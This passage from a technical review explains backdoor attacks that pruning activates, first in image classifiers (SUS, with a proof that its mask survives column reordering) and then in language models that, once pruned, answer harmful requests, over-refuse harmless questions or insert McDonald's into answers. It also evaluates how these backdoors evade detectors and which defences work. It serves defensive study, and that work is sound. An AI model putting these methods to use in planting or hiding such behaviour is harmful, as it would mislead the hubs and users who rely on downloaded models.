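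All the rows of a layer share the same columns, so the tool needs a single column order for the whole matrix. Pool and Yu judge an order by the total magnitude of the weights that survive pruning. Sixteen columns have nearly 21 trillion possible orders, which produce only 2.6 million different groupings. With 32 columns there are nearly 60 quintillion groupings, too many to test. Their search starts from the original order and takes the groups two at a time. It tries all 35 ways of dividing each pair's eight columns, adopts the change that increases the total most, and repeats until no change increases it. It then swaps two random columns and searches again, by default up to 100 times, in case this leads to a better order.

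Small networks have the most to gain from reordering columns before 2:4 pruning. On ImageNet, MobileNet v2 lost 1.98 percentage points of accuracy after plain 2:4 pruning and retraining, but lost none when Pool and Yu reordered its columns first. With reordering, SqueezeNet v1.0 gained 0.60 points instead of losing 4.01. The larger ResNet-50 did not lose accuracy either way. No search for a better column order took more than three minutes on one GPU, so an attacker who targets edge devices should expect some users to run one.

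A row of eight weights is enough to show the danger to the attacker. Suppose their magnitudes are

(0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.05, 0.15).

Plain 2:4 pruning keeps 0.9 and 0.8 from the first four weights and 0.2 and 0.3 from the last four, for a total of 2.2. It deletes 0.7, the third-largest weight in the row. If the tool swaps the third and seventh columns, the groups become (0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.15). Pruning then keeps 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the total rises to 2.7.

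Suppose a unit fires when its score exceeds 2.0, and the attacker hides a backdoor in it by giving negative values to the four weights that plain pruning deletes. When the trigger sets every input to 1, the dense row scores 1.2 and the unit does not fire. After plain pruning, the score is 2.2 and the unit fires. After reordering and pruning, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the unit does not fire because the strongest hiding weight, −0.7, remains.

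### The row constraint and its proof

Guo and colleagues made two versions of the attack, which differ in how small the hiding weights must be:

- SUS-F applies a group constraint. Each hiding weight must be smaller in magnitude than both kept weights in its group of four.
- SUS-R applies a row constraint. Each hiding weight must be smaller in magnitude than every kept weight in its row.

The group constraint is enough for plain 2:4 pruning, but not when the weights are reordered. The row of eight weights satisfies it, yet reordering still kept the 0.7 from being pruned. The row constraint would not have allowed that weight, because the smallest kept weight in the row is 0.2.

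The row constraint fixes the mask under any order that maximises the total surviving magnitude, which is what the search looks for. The proof takes four steps, for a row of *m* weights where *m* is a multiple of four:

1. In any column order, 2:4 pruning keeps *m*/2 weights in the row. Their total magnitude can't exceed that of the *m*/2 largest weights.
2. The attacker's mask marks two weights in each group, which is also *m*/2 in total. Under the row constraint, each marked weight is larger than every hiding weight in the row, so the marked weights are the *m*/2 largest.
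3. In the original order, each group contains two marked weights and two hiding weights, so pruning keeps exactly the marked ones. Every row reaches the limit from step 1, and no other order can do better.
4. The search can therefore end on a different order only if it ties with the original, which requires every row to reach its limit again. Replacing a marked weight with a smaller hiding weight would lower the row's total, so only one set of weights reaches the limit. The new order must keep that same set.

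Let P be the matrix that reorders the columns and Pᵀ the one that restores them. The mask after reordering, written in the original column order, is 𝓜₂:₄(WP)Pᵀ, where 𝓜₂:₄ is the plain 2:4 rule. The proof shows that this mask equals 𝓜₂:₄(W) for every P that maximises the surviving magnitude. Pool and Yu's search does not always find the best order for an ordinary network, but here it starts from a best order. They show that their random swaps never leave the search with a worse order than the one it had reached before them.

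The guarantee does not hold for every column order. The row (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) satisfies the row constraint if the four weights of 0.1 are the hiding weights. But if 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are in the same group, pruning deletes the 0.7 and keeps one of the hiding weights in the other group. A tool that maximises magnitude would not produce this order, but a tool with a different objective might. *PermLLM* (2025), a method for language models, learns the column order through training instead of using a handcrafted importance score, so the proof does not apply to it.

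The row constraint also reduces how much the hiding weights can lower the trigger's score. In the row of eight weights, the four hiding weights can lower it by just under 0.8, compared with just under 2.0 under the group constraint. A floor of 0.5 on the kept weights would raise the row constraint's limit to at least 2.0. For SUS-R, Guo and colleagues therefore set the floor, τ, at the 75th percentile of the network's initial weight magnitudes.

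### Results on ten networks

Guo and colleagues tested ten networks on three datasets: a small four-layer network on MNIST's handwritten digits, eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Tiny ImageNet. The MNIST network started from random weights and the other nine from weights trained on ImageNet. In each dataset, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training images with a trigger. The trigger was a white square in the corner for MNIST, a small coloured patch in a random position for Tiny ImageNet, and a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 trigger would be hard to reproduce in front of a camera.

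The table gives averages over the ten networks, after pruning with NVIDIA's library and without retraining. Guo and colleagues also ran Tian and colleagues' method under the same conditions.

| Attack | Dense accuracy (%) | Dense attack success (%) | Attack success, plain 2:4 (%) | Attack success, reordered 2:4 (%) | Accuracy, reordered 2:4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 92.7 | 1.4 | 99.4 | 67.9 | 91.1 |
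| SUS-F | 92.5 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| SUS-R | 92.0 | 4.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 92.9 |

All three attacks almost always succeeded after plain 2:4 pruning. Reordering greatly weakened only the older method, whose success rate fell to 35.8% on DenseNet121 and 29.9% on WideResNet101. However, that method's backdoor is trained for the pruning the attacker expects, so an attacker who expected reordering could try to include it in the training. This would be slow, because the tool would have to search for a new column order repeatedly as the weights changed.

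SUS-F did nearly as well as SUS-R without any guarantee. Reordering left nine of its ten networks unchanged, and the whole shortfall came from the digit reader, where success fell from 100% to 94.6%. Most of the networks were probably unaffected because their hiding weights start at zero and never had to grow large enough for reordering to save them from pruning. An attacker can also run NVIDIA's tool before uploading the model to see whether the backdoor survives, so the guarantee's main benefit in these experiments was to make that check unnecessary.

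NVIDIA's library does not output the mask it uses after reordering, so Guo and colleagues could not compare it directly with the mask used without reordering. Instead, they divided the total magnitude of the weights that survived without reordering by the total with it, and took a ratio near 1 to mean that the masks were similar. The ratio was 1.00 for every SUS-R network, as the proof implies. They also claim that attacks are weaker when the ratio is lower, but their figures support this poorly. With the older method, attacks at a ratio of 0.98 had success rates from 35.8% to 91.8%. The lowest ratio, 0.96, was for SUS-F on the digit reader, where the attack still worked 94.6% of the time.

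Both versions of SUS hid the backdoor less well in the dense model than the older method did. In the worst case, the digit-recognition model under SUS-R, the trigger worked on 9.5% of images before pruning, compared with 0.3% for the older method. Someone who knew the trigger would notice this, but a hub normally doesn't know it.

An attacker must also guess which tool the user has. NVIDIA's library prunes convolutional and fully connected layers, while PyTorch's 2:4 tool and the Hugging Face and torchao tools built on it prune only fully connected ones. Most convolutional networks have just one fully connected layer, at the end, which leaves few hiding weights. To make the attack work with PyTorch, Guo and colleagues replaced that layer with three. The attack then succeeded on at least 99.7% of images after pruning, and on no more than 9.5% before. A careful user might question the extra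 layers because they visibly change a well-known design. Guo and colleagues write that this version also works with NVIDIA's library, but they give figures only for PyTorch.

### Neural Cleanse, ABS and CLP

Guo and colleagues applied three defences to the dense models, as a hub would. One of them, Neural Cleanse, finds a patch for each label and flags the model if any patch is smaller than a threshold, which is the median patch size minus a multiple of the typical deviation from the median. No SUS model had a patch below its threshold, but some came close. Under SUS-R, the smallest patch for the digit reader measured 35 against a threshold of 32, and for WideResNet50 it measured 67 against 62. Under SUS-F, WideResNet50 measured 86 against 78. Other margins were wider, such as 42 against 19 for ResNet18 under SUS-F.

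A defender could raise the threshold slightly and catch the cases closest to it. It is unclear whether this would help, because Guo and colleagues report only the smallest patch over all labels, not which label it belonged to. They also give no results for clean versions of the same networks, so the number of false alarms at a higher threshold is unknown.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the output of individual units and checks whether images switch to a particular label. It then ranks the labels by how suspicious they are. The attacker's target was never among the top three, which Guo and colleagues count as evasion. But ABS named three other labels for every model, and hub operators who don't know the target can't tell that these are wrong. Results for clean models would again have helped. Guo and colleagues ran neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse on the vision transformer, because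 the available ABS code does not support that design and Neural Cleanse would have taken several GPU-days for 200 labels.

Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) tries to repair a model rather than check it for a backdoor. It deletes channels that could amplify a change in their input unusually strongly. On several SUS networks, CLP left accuracy and attack success unchanged to the first decimal place, so it probably deleted few or no channels. On others it did delete channels, and accuracy fell by up to 3.9 points. When Guo and colleagues then applied 2:4 pruning, the backdoor still worked on 96.9% to 100% of images.

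All three tests are limited as evidence of stealth because Guo and colleagues did not run them on the pruned model, where the backdoor is active. Neural Cleanse and ABS look for an active backdoor, and the dense model barely has one. The paper's appendices compare the average internal values for clean and triggered images in two networks, the digit reader and ResNet18, before and after pruning. The values are nearly the same in the dense models and clearly different in the pruned ones. This confirms that pruning activates the backdoor, but a defender could not repeat the comparison without knowing the trigger.

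SUS does not disguise the pruned model, which comes from standard training on poisoned data. Tian and colleagues found that running detectors after pruning exposed most of the older attack's backdoors. The same may hold for SUS, at least when the trigger is a small fixed patch like the one on the digits. The blended Hello Kitty picture may be harder for Neural Cleanse to find because, like RIBAC's trigger, it covers the whole image.

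### Fine-tuning after pruning

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the pruned models on a set of clean images 10% the size of the training set. The backdoor survived, with success rates of at least 99.7% on every network. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it.

NVIDIA's recommended procedure for 2:4 sparsity, which Pool and Yu followed, repeats the entire original training after pruning, so this test was mild by comparison. A user with the full training data and the patience to do this might weaken the backdoor more. Many users who download a model have neither, and they would have no reason to retrain the SUS models, because pruning raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points on all eight CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy rose because the attacker had trained the pruned network first, and the hiding weights then made the dense network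 slightly worse.

Fine-tuning the dense model before pruning could matter more, because it changes the hiding weights as well as the kept ones and might push some past the constraint. Guo and colleagues did not try this.

### What a hub could check

Guo and colleagues leave defences against SUS to future work. The closest defences from 2026 target backdoors that quantization activates, and some of their ideas apply to pruning better than others.

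*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends auditing the compressed model in its final configuration and testing it under several compression methods to look for inconsistent behaviour. The first suggestion suits 2:4 sparsity well because 2:4 pruning has only a few variants, whereas Tian and colleagues had to ask hubs to test models at many pruning rates. A hub could prune each upload with NVIDIA's tool and with PyTorch's, then run its detectors on the results. The SUS-R proof would even help the hub, because the hub would be testing exactly the network that users will run. Looking for inconsistent behaviour is less useful if the hub only compares plain with reordered pruning, since SUS-R makes the two identical.

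*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) concerns malicious adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user attaches to a trusted model. Its defence runs the adapter on both the full-precision and the quantized model and checks for new errors on the user's own task. A similar comparison of dense and pruned models on ordinary images would miss SUS, because its pruned models are as accurate as the dense ones until the trigger appears. Many quantization backdoors are easier to expose because they need no trigger. *ReQOR* (2026), a repair method for language models, describes backdoors that quantization alone activates, so they can show up in ordinary use. Egashira and colleagues have built language-model attacks that pruning activates in the same way.

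Another defence, in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), starts from the shift that quantization causes in the weights, which the defender can calculate by subtracting the original weights from the quantized ones. For pruning, the equivalent shift is

M ⊙ W − W = −(1 − M) ⊙ W.

In a SUS model, this consists only of the hiding weights with their signs reversed. A defender can therefore identify the weights that suppress the backdoor, but can't restore them on the device without losing the 2:4 pattern and the speed it provides.

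The row constraint may itself give SUS-R away. It requires the larger half of every row to fall exactly two to each group of four, in every pruned layer. If the magnitudes in a row of 64 weights were in random order, the chance of this would be

6¹⁶ / C(64, 32),

or about 1.5 in a million, where C(64, 32) is the number of ways to choose 32 weights from 64. A legitimate model can show the same pattern if its developer has already applied 2:4 pruning, but then half its weights are zero, which is easy to see.

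A hub could look for a looser version of this sign by checking whether the column search finds any improvement. Reordering raised the accuracy of all eleven ordinary networks that Pool and Yu tested, so their original column orders were presumably not the best available. The search found no improvement for any SUS-R network, or for nine of the ten SUS-F networks. Nobody has tested this as a detector, and an attacker who knew about it could break the pattern in some rows and accept a backdoor that is less certain to appear.

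## Language models that turn harmful once pruned

SUS can guarantee its backdoor because it targets a single pruning rule. People who prune a language model can choose from several rules and sparsities, but Egashira and colleagues showed in October 2025 that an attack can still work without that guarantee. They presented their attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and describe it as the first to be triggered by pruning a large language model.

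The attacker uploads a model that behaves well until a user prunes it. The pruned model then helps with dangerous requests, refuses harmless ones or inserts a brand name into its answers. Pruning alone triggers this behaviour, so people encounter it in ordinary use, whereas the image backdoors in the previous two sections also needed a trigger in the input. The user who prunes the model means no harm, unlike the attacker in *Mask2Shield* (2026), who removes units from a released model to weaken its safety training.

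### Three ways to score a weight

Egashira and colleagues tested three pruning rules. Each gives every weight a score and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to output i of a layer. Let X be a table of the layer's inputs on some sample text, known as calibration data, with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) and one column for each input. The size of column j, written ‖Xⱼ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scores are:

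- magnitude pruning: |wᵢⱼ|
- Wanda: |wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖
- SparseGPT: wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Magnitude pruning needs no calibration text. Wanda protects a small weight if its input is usually large. SparseGPT also accounts for whether other inputs carry the same information. The denominator of its score is large when input j is weak or when other inputs can replace it, so the weight gets a low score. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible.

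If the four inputs to the earlier row (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4) have sizes 5, 5, 3 and 5, the Wanda scores are 4.5, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0. Wanda and magnitude pruning both delete the −0.3 first, but Wanda deletes the 0.6 next, while magnitude pruning deletes the −0.4.

SparseGPT often ranks weights much as Wanda does. If the inputs are uncorrelated, XᵀX is diagonal with entries ‖Xⱼ‖². Apart from λ, the SparseGPT score is then the square of the Wanda score, and squaring doesn't change the order. The bigger difference is that SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights after pruning to keep the layer's output on the calibration data close to what it was before, while magnitude pruning and Wanda leave them unchanged.

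### Predicting the first weights to go

The attacker needs only a few weights that pruning will reliably set to zero, like the −0.3 in the example row. To find them, Egashira and colleagues scored the clean model's weights once, using general web text as calibration data, and marked the lowest-scoring 1% or 5%.

The choice of pruning rule matters little for the marked weights. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) compared the pruning masks in one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and one of Qwen3-4B. Magnitude pruning also deleted 91% to 94% of the weights that Wanda or SparseGPT deleted. The rank correlation between magnitude and the other two scores was 0.91 to 0.96. The rules are most likely to differ on weights near the cut-off, and the marked weights are far below it.

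The attacker doesn't need to know the sparsity either. A weight in the lowest 5% goes at 20% sparsity and also at 50%. Under 2:4 pruning, it survives only if at least two of the other three weights in its group have even lower scores. For a weight that ranks above a share u of all the weights, and with the weights in random order, the chance of that is

3u² − 2u³.

The chance of a weight surviving 2:4 pruning averages 0.24% over the lowest 5%, so pruning should delete more than 99.7% of the marked weights. In the experiments, 2:4 pruning with Wanda deleted 97.9% of them on one model and at least 99.2% on the other four. With SparseGPT, it deleted only 92% to 94%.

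The attacker's prediction of which weights the user would prune could have been wrong, because the user's calibration data differed from the attacker's and because the attack itself changed the weights after the attacker had scored them. Training noticeably raised the scores of the marked weights, but the scores generally stayed low enough for the user to prune those weights.

### Injecting the behaviour, then repairing the model

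With the scores in hand, the attacker trains the model twice:

1. The first round teaches the model the bad behaviour and changes only weights that are likely to stay. In the main experiments, this was half of all the weights.
2. The second round teaches the model to behave well again and changes only the marked weights, which are likely to go.

Both rounds also include ordinary questions, with a penalty for straying from the clean model's answers. Write W for the clean weights, A for the changes from the first round and R for the changes from the second. The user downloads W + A + R and applies a mask M. Since M is zero at nearly every position where R is not,

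M ⊙ (W + A + R) ≈ M ⊙ (W + A).

The pruned model is therefore close to the one that existed between the two rounds, with some of its less important weights missing.

Suppose that the model complies with a harmful request when the example row's score is above 1.0, and that the request sets all four inputs to 1. The full row scores 0.8, so the model refuses. The attacker has used the −0.3 weight for the repair. If a user prunes one weight in four, both magnitude pruning and Wanda remove that weight, which raises the score to 1.1, and the model complies.

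SUS can use half the weights of a layer to hide its backdoor. Egashira and colleagues use far fewer because their user might prune only 20% of the weights. Their repair depends on a few weights that are pruned first, so even mild pruning removes almost all of it, while the bad behaviour is spread over half the model. A repair spread over more weights would partly survive pruning. When they used 10% of the weights to repair a model that complied with harmful requests, their attack worked noticeably less often after pruning.

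The minimum size of the repair set depends on the behaviour. For harmful compliance, repairing 1% of the weights was generally enough to restore the model's refusals, perhaps because the clean model had already learned to refuse and relearned it easily. A model trained to refuse everything needed at least 5% to become useful again. With brand names, a larger repair set suppressed the behaviour better before pruning but also weakened it after pruning. The main experiments used 5% for the first two behaviours and 1% for brand names.

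### Five models, seven ways to prune them

Egashira and colleagues attacked the chat versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They pruned each one in seven ways with the tools of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and tested three scenarios:

- In the jailbreak scenario, the model should help with harmful requests. Another language model graded the answers to 300 such requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a success.
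- In the over-refusal scenario, the model should turn down harmless questions and give an excuse. The test used 1,500 questions.
- In the content-injection scenario, the model should mention McDonald's in its answers to the same 1,500 questions.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five models.

| Pruning | Jailbreak (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Content injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
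| None | 0.0–9.3 | 0.5–2.1 | 0.1–1.1 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89.3–95.7 | 92.7–97.0 | 61.5–94.3 |
| Wanda, 20% | 87.3–96.3 | 91.1–95.2 | 27.3–75.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–79.7 | 63.2–98.8 | 62.5–96.1 |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0 | 95.5–98.4 | 96.6–99.5 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7 | 25.1–78.8 | 1.7–24.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7 | 18.7–57.7 | 4.7–34.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3 | 44.6–98.7 | 9.4–62.1 |

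The paper's abstract reports peak attack success rates of 95.7% for jailbreaks, 98.7% for over-refusal and 99.5% for content injection. These are the highest rates among the three models in its main table. Mistral and Gemma, which are not in that table, slightly exceed the jailbreak and over-refusal peaks. The peaks fairly represent the results for magnitude pruning and for Wanda at 50% sparsity, but the rates with SparseGPT are often much lower.

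In some of the weak results, the attack added little or nothing to the effect of pruning. Pruning alone makes a model somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests, so an attacked model should be compared with a clean model pruned the same way. Under SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern, the attacked Llama gave harmful answers to 19.3% of requests and the clean Llama to 18.7%. The attacked Mistral did so for 55.7%, compared with 62.3% for the clean one, so the attack had made it slightly safer. The low rates for content injection do show an effect, because a clean model almost never mentions McDonald's, while an attacked model with a rate of 4.7% promotes it in about one answer out of 21.

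Before pruning, the attacked version of Mistral gives harmful answers to only 6.7% of requests, compared with 43.7% for the clean version. Someone choosing between the two on a safety benchmark would pick the attacked one.

The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. Egashira and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and mathematics on each model, and the three main models' average scores changed by between −2.9 and +1.2 points. But the Qwen model for the jailbreak scenario fell from 80.1% to 68.5% on school mathematics problems, a drop that a careful hub operator could have noticed.

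They also attacked two larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion weights, without retuning anything. Magnitude pruning and Wanda at 20% and 50% still activated the bad behaviour in at least 76% of cases. SparseGPT activated it less often as the model grew. With the 2:4 pattern, it activated content injection in only 0.6% of the largest model's answers.

### Why SparseGPT is harder to exploit

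Poor prediction of the pruning mask does not explain the attack's low success rates with SparseGPT. At 20% sparsity, SparseGPT and Wanda each deleted 99.7% of the marked weights in the jailbreak version of Llama, but the attack succeeded on 22.0% of requests with SparseGPT and 93.3% with Wanda.

The more likely reason is that SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights. In the example row, suppose that the second and fourth inputs are always equal in the calibration data. When SparseGPT deletes the −0.3 that held the repair, it can move the repair to another weight by lowering the −0.4 to −0.7, which leaves the output exactly as it was. The harmful request then scores 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.8, so the model still refuses.

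The attack's success against SparseGPT depends on the calibration text, which may be because SparseGPT preserves a layer's output only on that text. Egashira and colleagues replaced the user's general calibration text with Open Platypus, a set of reasoning tasks. On Qwen at 50% sparsity, over-refusal fell from 67.8% to 28.3% with SparseGPT but only from 98.4% to 97.3% with Wanda. When they used school mathematics problems instead, over-refusal with SparseGPT was still 62.5%. A user therefore can't count on an unusual choice of text to disable the attack.

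### Calibrating with refusals and restoring weights

A user can choose the calibration text deliberately. Egashira and colleagues built a set of 512 samples, each containing several harmful requests followed by refusals. They also tried restoring 5% of the weights after pruning. One method restored exactly the weights that the attacker had used for the repair, which a real user wouldn't know. The other restored the 5% with the lowest scores in the model that the user had downloaded. The table gives jailbreak success rates at 50% sparsity without restored weights and at 45% sparsity with them.

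| Model and rule | No defence (%) | Calibration with refusals (%) | Repaired weights restored (%) | Lowest-scoring weights restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

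Calibration with refusals nearly eliminated the attack under SparseGPT but didn't help under Wanda. The 0.1% success rate for Llama can't be exact, since one success in 300 requests is 0.3%, but it is clearly close to zero. The difference between the methods is consistent with how they use calibration text. Wanda uses it only to measure the size of each input, so the text can affect which weights are removed but not the values of those that remain. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce the downloaded model's outputs, which are refusals when the requests are harmful.

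The defence lowered SparseGPT's average benchmark score by 3.2 to 4.2 points. It also works only if the user correctly guesses which behaviour the attacker has hidden. Someone who calibrates with refusals to prevent a jailbreak has no reason to expect protection against hidden advertising, and might even encourage over-refusal. Egashira and colleagues tested the defence only in the jailbreak scenario.

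Restoring the right weights worked for both rules and, in five of the six cases, brought the rate below that of a clean model pruned to 50%. Restoring the lowest-scoring weights was much less effective because the second round of training had raised the scores of many repaired weights above the lowest 5%.

A user might also be able to identify them by comparing the upload with the clean model the attack started from, which is usually public. Subtracting the clean weights from the uploaded ones gives A + R. The user could also calculate the original scores on the clean model, which the first version of the defence assumes are known. Nobody has tested this outside that idealised experiment. An attacker could respond by hiding which model the upload came from, or by presenting the changes as a useful specialisation. If the upload offers nothing that the clean model lacks, the simplest defence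 is to prune the clean model instead.

### Fine-tuning and quantization after pruning

Egashira and colleagues also pruned the jailbreak version of Qwen to the 2:4 pattern and then fine-tuned it, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Fine-tuning on general instructions made the model more capable but did not stop the harmful answers. When half of the training examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero within five training steps, and the model became about as capable as it had with general instructions alone.

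This defence needs only five training steps, the least computation of any that worked. Like calibration with refusals, it has the weakness that the user must know what kind of bad behaviour to train against. Jailbreaks are a familiar risk, so a developer who already plans to fine-tune after pruning could reasonably mix in some refusals every time.

Quantizing the pruned model had little effect on the attack. When Egashira and colleagues stored the model's weights in 8 or 4 bits, success rates were between 85% and 128% of their earlier values. At 4 bits, the jailbreak rate fell from 76.7% to 69.3% under Wanda and rose from 50.7% to 64.7% under SparseGPT. Developers of edge devices often combine pruning with quantization, so the attack would probably still work after the quantization step.

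### Attacks that quantization or fine-tuning activates

The same idea works with other changes that users make to a model, such as quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors that activate only after quantization date back to 2021. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* credits earlier work by Egashira and others with bringing them to text-generating models, including the small models Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. The attacker trains the bad behaviour into the model, calculates the range in which each weight still rounds to the same value, and repairs the model within those ranges. Rounding then cancels the repair, as deleting weights does in the pruning attack.

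An attack built for one kind of compression usually fails with another. Zhan and colleagues reran the pruning attack in the content-injection scenario. It worked on 67% of questions after Wanda pruned the model to 20% sparsity and on 8% after 4-bit quantization. A recent attack built for quantization worked on 96% after quantization and 1% after pruning. The 67% is close to the 63.5% reported for Llama in the original paper, but the two papers share four authors, all at ETH Zurich, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

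Their own attack covers quantization, pruning and merging (averaging a model's weights with those of another model) all at once. It drops the separate rounds of training and the marked weights. The attacker minimises

L_good(W) + Σ_T λ_T · L_bad(T(W)),

where T runs over the changes a user might make and λ_T sets the importance of each one. The first term rewards good behaviour in the uploaded model, and the others reward bad behaviour in each changed version. Tian and colleagues trained their image classifiers in much the same way. Running every real compression tool during training would be far too slow, so Zhan and colleagues use cheap imitations. Random noise stands in for quantization, and magnitude pruning at a random sparsity between 20% and 50% stands in for all the rules that delete single weights. They also drop whole layers at random to imitate structured pruning.

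Zhan and colleagues tested four models and 13 changes in three scenarios: jailbreaking, content injection, and a backdoor that makes the model answer in Chinese when the question contains a certain phrase. The success rate exceeded 20%, a low threshold, in 137 of 156 cases. At 20% sparsity, the jailbreak rate on Llama was 95% for magnitude pruning, 94% for Wanda and 83% for SparseGPT. The SparseGPT rate is far above the older attack's 22.0%, partly because Zhan and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while the older test required the answer to be harmful.

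Content injection on Llama was weaker, at 47% under Wanda and 15% under SparseGPT, and depended heavily on how much the user pruned. Under Wanda, it rose from 2% at 10% sparsity to 98% at 30%. The broader attack was also easier to notice in some of the uploaded models. The Llama model with the Chinese backdoor solved 47.6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 63.4% for the clean model.

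Fine-tuning can also activate such behaviour, and members of the same group have built an attack specifically for that. Zhan and colleagues did not design their attack to work this way, but fine-tuning their unpruned content-injection model on Wikipedia text still activated the behaviour. The model mentioned McDonald's in 71% of its answers after 100 steps and in 46% after 1,500. Fine-tuning on programming exercises never activated it. Fine-tuning with refusals was the least demanding remedy for the older attack, so these results are a reason for caution about relying on it. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model needs to test it again afterwards, even if the training data is harmless.

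### From server software to phones

Egashira and colleagues chose vLLM because it made pruning convenient. But according to the documentation of LLM Compressor, vLLM's compression tool, it no longer supports sparse compression, including the 2:4 pattern, because of a lack of hardware support and user interest. In March 2026, a developer on the project proposed removing the tests for it (Sayers, 2026). Jetson owners can still prune to the 2:4 pattern with other software, but fewer people will now prune a downloaded language model with a couple of commands, which was the scenario Egashira and colleagues had in mind.

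Lack of interest is understandable, because these rules badly damage language models without retraining. Clean Llama averages 67.3 on the five benchmarks. With the 2:4 pattern, its average falls to 27.2 under SparseGPT and 22.1 under Wanda, and at 50% sparsity without a fixed pattern it falls to about 45. With magnitude pruning at 50%, it averages 22.5 and solves none of the school mathematics problems. The paper reports no attack at that setting. Clean Qwen loses less, keeping 57.0 of its 71.2 points under Wanda at 50%.

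Removing 20% of a model's weights barely reduces its ability, and the attack works well at that level under magnitude pruning and Wanda. But pruning this lightly saves little space. If a device stores each remaining weight in 16 bits, plus one bit per position to mark which weights remain, the model shrinks by about 14%. Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it by up to 75%. The 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four weights, also saves less on a model that is already quantized. Four 4-bit weights take 16 bits, while the two that are kept take 12, including two bits each to record their positions, so the model shrinks by a quarter. A developer who has to fit a language model onto a phone would therefore normally quantize first, and attacks that quantization activates are the more immediate concern.

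A developer who prunes heavily will probably retrain the model afterwards. The only evidence on whether retraining removes the jailbreak is the experiment with Qwen, in which general fine-tuning left it in place. That experiment covers one model, one scenario and fairly little training.

The models in the original study are also large for a phone that has to run other apps. At 4 bits per weight, they take up about 3.5 to 4.5 gigabytes. Zhan and colleagues tested two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which have roughly 4 billion weights and would take up about 2 gigabytes each. The table gives the attack's success rates on these two models at 20% sparsity.

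| Model and scenario | Magnitude (%) | Wanda (%) | SparseGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, jailbreak | 90 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B, content injection | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| Phi-4-mini, jailbreak | 93 | 9 | 29 |
| Phi-4-mini, content injection | 99 | 92 | 39 |

Smaller models are clearly vulnerable too, but the results are uneven. The attack worked reliably on both models only with magnitude pruning, the rule the attacker imitated during training. Neither paper tested pruning attacks on models of one or two billion weights, which would fit most easily on a phone, or ran an attacked model on a phone.

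Structured pruning is more attractive for phones, but the original attack did not cover it. Zhan and colleagues used two tools that removed three layers from each model, about a tenth of the total. Their jailbreak then succeeded on 65% to 95% of requests across the four models, while content injection succeeded only 4% to 36% of the time. Which layers are removed depends on the tool and the calibration text, so they are harder to predict than the lowest-scoring 5% of single weights.

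Backdoors may reach edge devices more easily through models that process images. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes STRIPWAKE, a backdoor that responds to its trigger only under token compression, which discards parts of the image but doesn't change the model's weights. NVIDIA's TensorRT Edge-LLM and Intel's OpenVINO GenAI both offer token compression as a setting.

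The developer of a phone app is usually the one who prunes its model, and can test the compressed version before shipping it. Testing it with ordinary questions and harmful requests would expose most of the jailbreaks and refusals in these experiments, because they need no secret trigger. It would also expose constant mentions of McDonald's. Rarer or subtler behaviour would be harder to catch, and the Chinese backdoor shows that an attacker can combine pruning with a secret phrase. After magnitude pruning of Qwen3-4B, the backdoor activated on 97% of questions containing the phrase and 2% of those without it.

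## Pruning as a defence against backdoors, and pruning as an attack

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed pruning as a way to remove a backdoor, three years before Tian and colleagues used it to activate one. A typical unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. On ordinary inputs, many units in a trained network output zero nearly all the time. Earlier researchers had found that a trigger activates some of these units, so a backdoor seems to use capacity that the ordinary task does not. The proposed defence deletes these units, which should remove the backdoor with little harm to accuracy.

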